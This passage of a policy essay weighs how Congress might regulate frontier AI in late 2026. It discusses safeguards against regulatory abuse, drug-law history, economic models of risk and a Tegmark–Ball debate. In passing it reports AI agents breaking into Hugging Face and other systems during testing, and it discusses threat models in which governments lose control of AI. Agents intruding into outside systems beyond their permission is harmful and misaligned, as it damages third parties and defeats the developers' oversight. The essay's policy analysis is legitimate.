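The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to do much less. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that any AI law could face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and that this creates a chance to pass a law that addresses the core concerns without giving up innovation.

Lorica, who also prefers existing law and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, is more specific about what a light law might contain. He would require developers to secure their training environments, watch for unauthorized activity by agents and report serious incidents. He thinks short delays to finish safety tests are reasonable. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research, because public use may not reveal what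 the model would do with access to a company's research tools.

These rules would have addressed the causes of the 2026 intrusions more directly than a ban on superintelligence. An inspector can check whether a test environment has an open internet connection without predicting the future of AI, so the rules would also leave officials little room for favoritism. Their main drawback is that nobody could stop a company whose model was dangerous but whose paperwork and network settings were in order. In such an emergency, officials would probably use export letters again, unless the law gave them a better procedure or banned such letters.

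### Safeguards against abuse

Congress could give a regulator the power to block models and still make that power hard to misuse. Each safeguard has a price:

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in speed or safety |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow list of risks | Blocking a model for political reasons | Officials cannot act on a danger that nobody listed |
| Published reasons | Inventing a safety concern to punish a critic | Writing them takes time, and details may help attackers |
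| Court review | Blocking a model without evidence | A dangerous model may stay in use during the case |
| Deadlines for decisions | Stalling a company by never deciding | Testers may miss something in a rush |
| Expiry dates | Keeping emergency powers after the emergency | Protection may lapse while Congress argues |
| Several licensed evaluators | Using one loyal evaluator to fail opponents or pass friends | Companies may look for the most lenient one |
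| Whistleblower protection | Hiding test results or illegal orders | Secrets may leak, and false alarms take time |
| Legislative oversight | Putting private pressure on companies | Reporting takes time, and more people learn secrets |

A narrow list would leave out abilities that nobody expected, such as the one behind the attack on HAWK. Congress could let the regulator add a risk to the list for six months, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress approved it. Officials could then respond quickly without permanently expanding their own power.

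The regulator could publish its conclusion without revealing how to carry out an attack, and give the technical evidence to a judge and the relevant committees in Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no technical details when he restricted Anthropic's models in June, which made it hard to tell whether he was responding to a real danger or acting on a grudge.

Courts can review a government action after it takes effect, so review doesn't have to delay it. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A law could similarly let the AI regulator block a model for 14 days, then require the regulator to persuade a judge to keep the block in place. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under such a law the government would have had to defend them in court before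 they ended.

A deadline is useful only if the law says what happens when officials miss it. Under US drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug without approval, however long that takes. An AI law could treat a missed deadline as permission when the possible harm is limited and reversible, and as refusal when a model might help with biological weapons.

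Expiry dates counter the ratchet effect that Robert Higgs described, in which emergency powers outlast the emergency. They can also end protections that are still needed. In July 2023, Congress let a program on terrorism risks at chemical plants expire, and federal inspectors lost their authority to check the most dangerous sites. An AI law could avoid a sudden gap by keeping basic duties, such as incident reporting, in force after the power to block models expires.

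Using several evaluators creates the problem Lorica sees in credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while banks paid their fees. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Manufacturers pay for its tests too, but fire insurers backed it from the start, and they lost money if a product that passed caused a fire. AI insurers have little historical data for setting prices, as Lorica says, so they cannot yet play the same role. Assigning evaluators by lot would be simpler.

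California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowing. SB 53 does not clearly cover an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired was partly about this kind of disclosure. If a law relies on outside evaluators, it should protect employees who speak to them.

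Congressional oversight would help most against informal pressure, which leaves no order for a court to review. A law could require officials to tell Congress within a week whenever they ask a company to delay or change a model. But committees tend to scrutinize a president from the other party more closely, so these reports alone may do little when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

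### The position in Congress

As of 5 December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republican majority. Tam lists several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

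The Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee. Like all unfinished bills, they will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be priorities from its first day.

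President Trump could veto any such bill, and his June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A ban is therefore very unlikely while he is in office. A law with mandatory tests and a limited power to block models has a better chance, especially since many safeguards that would reassure Republicans about regulators would also reassure Democrats about Trump.

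## Weighing a regulatory power grab against inaction

A regulator that can block AI models will sometimes permit a dangerous one and sometimes forbid a safe one. A stricter standard lets fewer dangerous models through but blocks more safe ones, and only better testing reduces both mistakes. A country with no regulator avoids blocking safe models by permitting every model, including the dangerous ones.

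People are far more likely to notice when regulators allow a dangerous product than when regulation prevents a useful one. Reporters can interview the victims of a dangerous product, but the people a missing product would have helped don't know what they missed. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to be too strict. AI companies partly correct for this by complaining loudly when the government blocks a model, but nobody complains about a model that a company never tried to build.

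### The evidence from drug regulation

The United States tightened its drug laws sharply in 1962, so economists can compare the years before and after. Under the earlier law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the company seeking to sell it had tested it inadequately.

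Some Americans took thalidomide even though it had not been approved. As the political scientist David Seidman explained in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* in 1977, companies could hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. The company sent 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave the drug to about 20,000 patients. Ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The drug therefore harmed Americans during testing, before any decision on approval, much as OpenAI's agents did their damage before release. An AI law that covered only the release of models would also miss harm done during testing.

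Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also removed the FDA's deadline for decisions and gave the agency control over human trials. These changes might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when its harms were discovered, and quotes two drug researchers who believe it could have passed under the new rules too. Seidman credits luck and Kelsey's dedication for keeping the drug off the US market, and a legislature can't count on either.

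The best-known estimate of how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier data on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law. His equation predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the entire drop to the law.

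According to Seidman's summary, patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because drug companies faced less competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

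His estimate relies on an equation based on only 15 years of data. The number of new compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, before the law could have had much effect. He attributed that fall to market conditions and predicted a recovery without the law, which nobody could observe. A comparison with Britain, which had looser rules, supports him somewhat. Slightly more new compounds reached the market in the United States than in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many did from 1966 to 1971. However, drug research was becoming less productive in Britain too, so the law probably did not cause the whole American decline.

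Peltzman may also have underestimated how many drugs were useless. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of a new drug would have dropped within four years as doctors learned the truth. Sales hardly dropped, but Seidman notes that a doctor learns little from treating patients without a controlled experiment. When the FDA had scientists review about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, they eventually judged some 1,050 ineffective.

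The estimate also leaves out any lives the law saved. Peltzman tried to include them in separate work. Seidman calls that work "necessarily highly speculative" because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented or how many cures it had delayed.

Critics of AI licensing can't apply Peltzman's figure directly to AI. He measured the loss from adding a test of usefulness to a law that already required safety, and the main AI proposals do not ask developers to prove that a model is useful. But his work shows that an approval rule can cause large losses even when every official is honest. Delay can also push people toward something less safe, such as when patients waiting for a drug try an unregulated remedy or a company waiting for an American model downloads a Chinese one.

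### Acting too early or too late

Officials must also decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

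Leaded gasoline followed this pattern. American refiners began adding lead in the 1920s, when a ban would have cost little but scientists still disputed the danger to the public. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but millions of cars ran on leaded fuel, and the United States did not finish removing lead from road fuel until 1996. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct.

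Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that the dilemma is harder with AI because AI advances in months. They want governments to build the ability to regulate now, so that they can choose later. Karnofsky (2024) adds in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature safety system would need statistics on past AI disasters, which nobody has, and could take decades to build. He therefore rejects both stopping AI and leaving it unregulated until such a system exists. He prefers rough safety measures that companies adopt early and revise often, as they do with their products.

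However, if companies can revise their rules frequently, they can weaken them as easily as strengthen them. Anthropic, which Karnofsky later joined, revised its safety policy to drop its promise to stop if it could not show that a model was safe. That risk is a reason to have legislators revise the important rules in public.

#### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector can use an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a harmful flaw that appears at an unpredictable time. If the flaw appears, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is worse the more capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes it less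 likely that the flaw exists.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists. If it exists, it has a 5% chance of appearing in any year, and half the sectors that have switched cannot go back. A sector that switches immediately therefore has a 0.5% yearly chance of getting stuck (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that the flaw exists has fallen to about 3%, and the yearly chance of getting stuck is below 0.1%.

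Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because it does more damage if it has the flaw, and because a few years of delay matter relatively little when rapid growth is expected. The result reverses if the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output.

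In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a temporary ban on AI in the sectors where a disaster would do the most harm.

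The 40- and 60-year figures depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, they would learn little during a long wait, and the authors say that small experiments might then be better. The model also covers only adoption, not accidents during development. For example, agents that a developer is testing could break into a bank's computers even if the bank had not yet adopted AI.

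The economist Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion with another model, in which making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Like existing liability law, this approach works only for harms that a company can afford to pay for.

#### How much risk is worth taking for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), another economist, Charles Jones, asks when faster growth would justify a risk of human extinction. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Estimates of what Americans will pay for safety imply that a year of life is worth about six times that year's consumption. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, and society should stop immediately.

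As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. At a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of rapid AI growth before stopping | Total rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
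|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 (extra consumption loses value quickly) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to roughly 25% to 30%, given a risk aversion of 2 or 3. Without the longer lives, the limit is 2% to 5%.

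Jones calls the yearly risks in his model "completely made up". Raising the risk from 1% to 2% can change the result from 40 years of AI growth to an immediate halt, so no government could use the model to set an acceptable level of risk. The model also leaves out safety research that might reduce the danger while society waits. But it does explain why people who agree on every fact can disagree about stopping. Someone who hopes AI will cure a fatal illness has more to gain from speed than someone healthy and comfortable.

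Safety research avoids part of this disagreement because it can reduce the risk without giving up the benefits, and funding it gives no official the power to block a model. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income on this research each year makes sense in most of his scenarios. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

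#### When governments might lose the choice

Waiting for better evidence is safe only if governments can still act once they have it. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett argued that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

His argument starts from the difference in how many chips it takes to train a model and to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, so inspectors can look for large data centers, but running the finished model may take only a few. Governments therefore have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model from being trained than of controlling its use. Ordering the developer to delete a trained model would not be enough, because nobody can yet prove to a rival government that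 no copies remain.

Barnett also grades how hard various developments would be to reverse:

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips; training spread over many small sites; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal to allow inspections |

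More efficient algorithms are a serious problem for any plan that relies on finding large data centers. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years at the slow end of that range, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fast end.

Nobody knows in advance which model or which shipment of chips would make control impossible, so Barnett wants governments to act early. He recommends five steps, none of which stops AI development: tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, researching ways to monitor data centers, making developers report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

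Barnett's table is more useful than a general warning about acting too late because it identifies what governments should watch. But anyone could have warned of an invisible point of no return in any past year, so a government can't use that warning alone to decide how much to spend or restrict. Some of his measures could also be hard to undo. He suggests chips that work only if their location is verified, and fewer direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large companies instead. A government could use such a system to shut down a critic's computers. Barnett expects the early steps to be fairly cheap, but he does not include that possibility in his estimate.

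### Adding abuse to the calculation

The regulator in Acemoglu and Lensman's model never favors a friend or punishes an enemy. A fuller comparison has to include both the chance that officials misuse their power and the chance that unregulated companies misuse theirs. A simple formula can include all of these factors. "Lasting abuse" here means a power grab that courts and voters cannot reverse within a few years. The values are invented and serve only to show how the parts combine.

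| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of an AI catastrophe without regulation | 0.05 |
| *r* | Share of that chance that regulation removes | 0.3 |
| *C* | Loss from the catastrophe | 1 |
| *b* | Chance of lasting abuse by unregulated companies | 0.01 |
| *d* | Share of that chance that regulation removes | 0.5 |
| *a* | Added chance of lasting abuse by the regulator | To be calculated |
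| *A* | Loss from lasting abuse | 0.5 |
| *k* | Ordinary cost of regulation, including delayed benefits | 0.002 |

Regulation is worth having if

*prC* + *bdA* > *aA* + *k*

The left side is the harm that regulation prevents. With these values, preventing catastrophes is worth 0.05 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.015, and preventing abuse by companies is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025. Subtracting the ordinary cost of 0.002 from the total of 0.0175 leaves 0.0155. Dividing that by the loss from abuse, 0.5, gives a break-even value for *a* of 0.031. Regulation is therefore worth having if it adds less than a 3.1% chance of lasting abuse.

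If regulation removes only a tenth of the catastrophe risk instead of three tenths, the break-even value falls to 1.1%. A regulator with a 2% chance of becoming a tool of lasting abuse would then not be worth having, though it would be if it removed three tenths of the risk. Supporters of a law therefore have to show that it would make AI much less dangerous, as well as that AI is dangerous. Opponents have to show more than that officials *could* abuse their power.

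Changing *p* as well gives these break-even values:

| Chance of catastrophe without regulation | Regulation removes a tenth of it | Regulation removes three tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 12.1% |

The formula can also be used to evaluate safeguards. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, lowering *a* by one percentage point is worth as much as raising *r* by ten percentage points. Requiring officials to persuade a judge might slow them down enough to cut *r* from 0.3 to 0.25, but the requirement would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of lasting abuse by more than half a percentage point.

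Three imaginary laws show how this affects the choice. All of their values are invented too, and *p*, *b*, *C* and *A* are the same as before:

| Law | *r* | *d* | *a* | *k* | Harm prevented | Harm and cost added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Testing, with blocks that a court reviews | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0175 | 0.007 | 0.0105 |
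| One official with broad discretionary power | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.035 | −0.0125 |

The law with the most powerful official prevents the most harm, but it adds more danger than it removes, so it is worse than no law. It becomes the best choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above 28%. That helps explain why people who expect disaster tend to accept sweeping powers that alarm others.

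The delay caused by regulation could also decide the question, even if no one abuses the power it grants. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose that AI would eventually halve that number and that regulation delays this by one year. The delay would lead to 30 million additional deaths, a harm of nearly 0.004 on a scale where everyone's death counts as 1. The law with court review would still be worth having. A five-year delay would do about 0.019 of harm, more than that law prevents, so even a perfectly honest regulator would do more harm than good. Supporters of a long pause therefore need a high estimate of the danger, or a reason to think that a pause would delay medicine much less.

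### Which abuse to count

The value *a* includes only the risk of abuse that a new law would add. The US government can already restrict models through export controls, procurement and informal pressure. If those powers carry a 3% chance of lasting abuse and a new law would raise it to 4%, then *a* is 1 percentage point. A critic who attributes the full 4% to the law is including the 3% that exists without it.

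The value of *a* can even be negative. Suppose a law replaces private letters to companies with published reasons and court review, and this lowers the chance of lasting abuse from 3% to 2%. With *A* at 0.5, that reduction is worth 0.005, which is more than the ordinary cost of 0.002, so the law would be worth having even if it prevented no catastrophe. But the law has to remove the old powers or make them harder to use. Otherwise it only adds to them, and *a* is positive.

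Inaction today may also lead to harsher regulation later. Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, warns that a disaster under weak safeguards could cause a public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. A legislature that writes a law in the week after a disaster is unlikely to spend much time on limits to a regulator's power, such as appeals and expiry dates. Some of the regulatory abuse that opponents fear should therefore count as a risk of inaction, weighted by the chance of such a disaster.

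Companies and governments can also abuse power together. If a president and a chief executive plan a power grab, that risk should count once, not separately for the company and the government. A new agency could raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the president controls the agency.

### Why reversible measures should come first

Nobody knows *r* or *a* for an agency that does not exist. A temporary law lets people learn about both before they commit to a permanent one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agency under the law with court review is equally likely to be trustworthy, with *a* at 1%, or easy to abuse, with *a* at 6%. A permanent law would have a net benefit of 0.0105 in the good case and a net loss of 0.0145 in the bad one. The average is a loss of 0.002, so Congress should reject it.

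Now suppose that the law expires after three years, that the trial shows which kind of agency it is, and that ending the law in the bad case limits the total loss to 0.001. The average is then a benefit of almost 0.005, so the same powers are worth granting for three years but not forever. This works only if the agency cannot entrench itself during the trial, so the first version of the law should leave out powers that would help it do so, such as control over who may own chips.

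Reversibility also matters when officials grant permission. They cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, whereas wrongly delaying it by three months deprives users of three months' access.

By this standard, incident reports, sealed test environments, outside evaluators and short, court-reviewed blocks should come early. A government can repeal all of them, and they would produce much of the evidence needed to estimate *r* and *a*. Merging the leading companies into a government project should come late, if at all, because it would be hard to undo.

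Starting with reversible measures also carries a risk. If Barnett is right, some dangers could become uncontrollable while legislators are still running trials. That risk is a good argument for short trials and for an emergency power that lapses unless a court or Congress renews it. It would justify a permanent power only if a temporary one could not address the danger in time.

### The limits of the calculation

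The formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Nobody can check a 5% chance of catastrophe against past AI catastrophes, and the break-even value of 3.1% is no more accurate than the guesses behind it. The formula is more useful for finding out which guess affects the decision. If two people disagree about *p* but would both support a law at either value, they don't need to settle *p* to agree on the law.

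A more serious problem is that the values depend on each other. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to level off, with no risk of catastrophe, or to continue, with a 10% risk. A regulator might remove half of any risk from weak models but only a tenth of the risk from powerful ones, which its testers no longer understand. On average, *p* is 5% and *r* is 0.3, as in the first example. But the risk exists only in the case where the regulator is least effective. The true value of *pr* is therefore half of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.005 instead of 0.015, and the break-even value of *a* falls from 3.1% to 1.1%.

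Jones similarly notes that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to pose an existential risk. It would be the most useful to a would-be dictator too, so *p*, *b*, *a* and *k* could all be high at the same time.

The quality of the agency links *r* and *a* in a more encouraging way. A president who can order an agency to fail a critic's safe model can also order it to pass a friend's dangerous one. Both are harder when the agency is independent and publishes its reasons. Safety and liberty therefore do not always conflict, although they do when a safeguard delays action in an emergency.

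Some losses are also hard to compare. Setting *A* at 0.5 and *C* at 1 means that a person would be indifferent between a guaranteed dictatorship and a coin toss between catastrophe and safety. Many people would refuse to compare them, and the rest would give very different answers. Someone the government has persecuted has reason to choose a higher *A*. The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Americans could vote for a regulator that made them safer by cutting other countries off from useful AI, and people in those countries would have no say.

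Some people also think it is worse for a government to create an oppressive power than to fail to prevent an accident, even if the losses are the same. The formula leaves out that difference, but it should matter to a legislator, who is responsible for the powers a law creates. Still, the difference can't excuse every failure to act, because leaving a known danger alone is also a decision.

### Who has to prove what

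When the evidence is this weak, much depends on who has to prove their case. Max Tegmark and Dean Ball disagreed about that in a late 2025 debate, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which had just published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Ball had recently left the White House and had not yet joined OpenAI.

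Tegmark thinks a company should have to persuade independent experts with no money at stake that a model's benefits exceed its harms. He compares this with nuclear power, where by his account a company must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. Requirements would be light for translation software and much heavier for more dangerous systems. He thinks no company could currently meet the requirements for superintelligence, and he would accept a 20-year wait.

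Ball argues that people who want a regulator must justify it. He points out that aviation officials check engines and other parts against specific standards, which engineers developed through long experience, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. AI has few such standards. He also worries about how far an AI agency's authority would spread. A panel that only decided whether a model would take over the world would not worry him much, though he still would not support it. But a panel that also considered jobs could block a useful model to protect workers from competition. This is a strong argument for limiting a regulator to a short list of risks, but a weaker argument against having one at all.

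Tegmark and Ball differ in the same way over drug regulation. Tegmark said thalidomide caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. That figure is about 10,000 times too high, since Seidman counts ten deformed babies from the drug's distribution in the United States. The real history supports Tegmark's proposal better, because an official who could demand evidence before approval kept the drug off the market. Ball replied that the FDA's methods suit drugs that work alike in large groups of people but fit badly with treatments designed for one patient. His point is that a law can preserve assumptions long after scientists have abandoned them.

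Tegmark put the chance of people losing control of superintelligence without regulation at more than 90%. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. With the invented values in the formula and *r* at 0.3, Tegmark should accept regulation unless it adds more than a 54% chance of lasting abuse. For Ball, the limit would be about 0.1%.

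Their disagreement over policy follows only partly from these estimates, though the host, Liron Shapira, concluded that the estimates explain it. Ball also said that an approval system could make AI less safe, which would make *r* negative, and that licensing would make a form of tyranny substantially more likely, which would make *a* large. Someone who believed both claims could expect a catastrophe and still oppose the regulator.

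Events since the debate give both Ball and Tegmark some support. Ball expected that companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. He also predicted that AI would solve famous mathematical problems without being a danger to humanity, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November fits this. Tegmark answered that a company may not know what its product will do, and OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

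Ball opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported another, SB 53, a year later, because a new OpenAI model that could reason step by step had convinced him that the risks from biology and hacking were more realistic. He also agrees with Tegmark that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster whose damages exceed a company's assets. But his preferred method, in which standards develop gradually from experience, works only if accidents are small enough to learn from. Under Tegmark's method, a temporary ban becomes permanent without anyone choosing that if experts cannot agree on what would count as proof of safety.

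The burden of proof should depend on what each side wants to do and whether others can undo it. A developer should have to prove more to publish the weights of a powerful model than to sell access it can withdraw, and an official should have to prove more to gain a permanent power to license models than to require incident reports or impose a 14-day block. A plausible but unproven danger could justify a short delay, but a longer delay would require evidence that the danger is real and that the delay reduces it.
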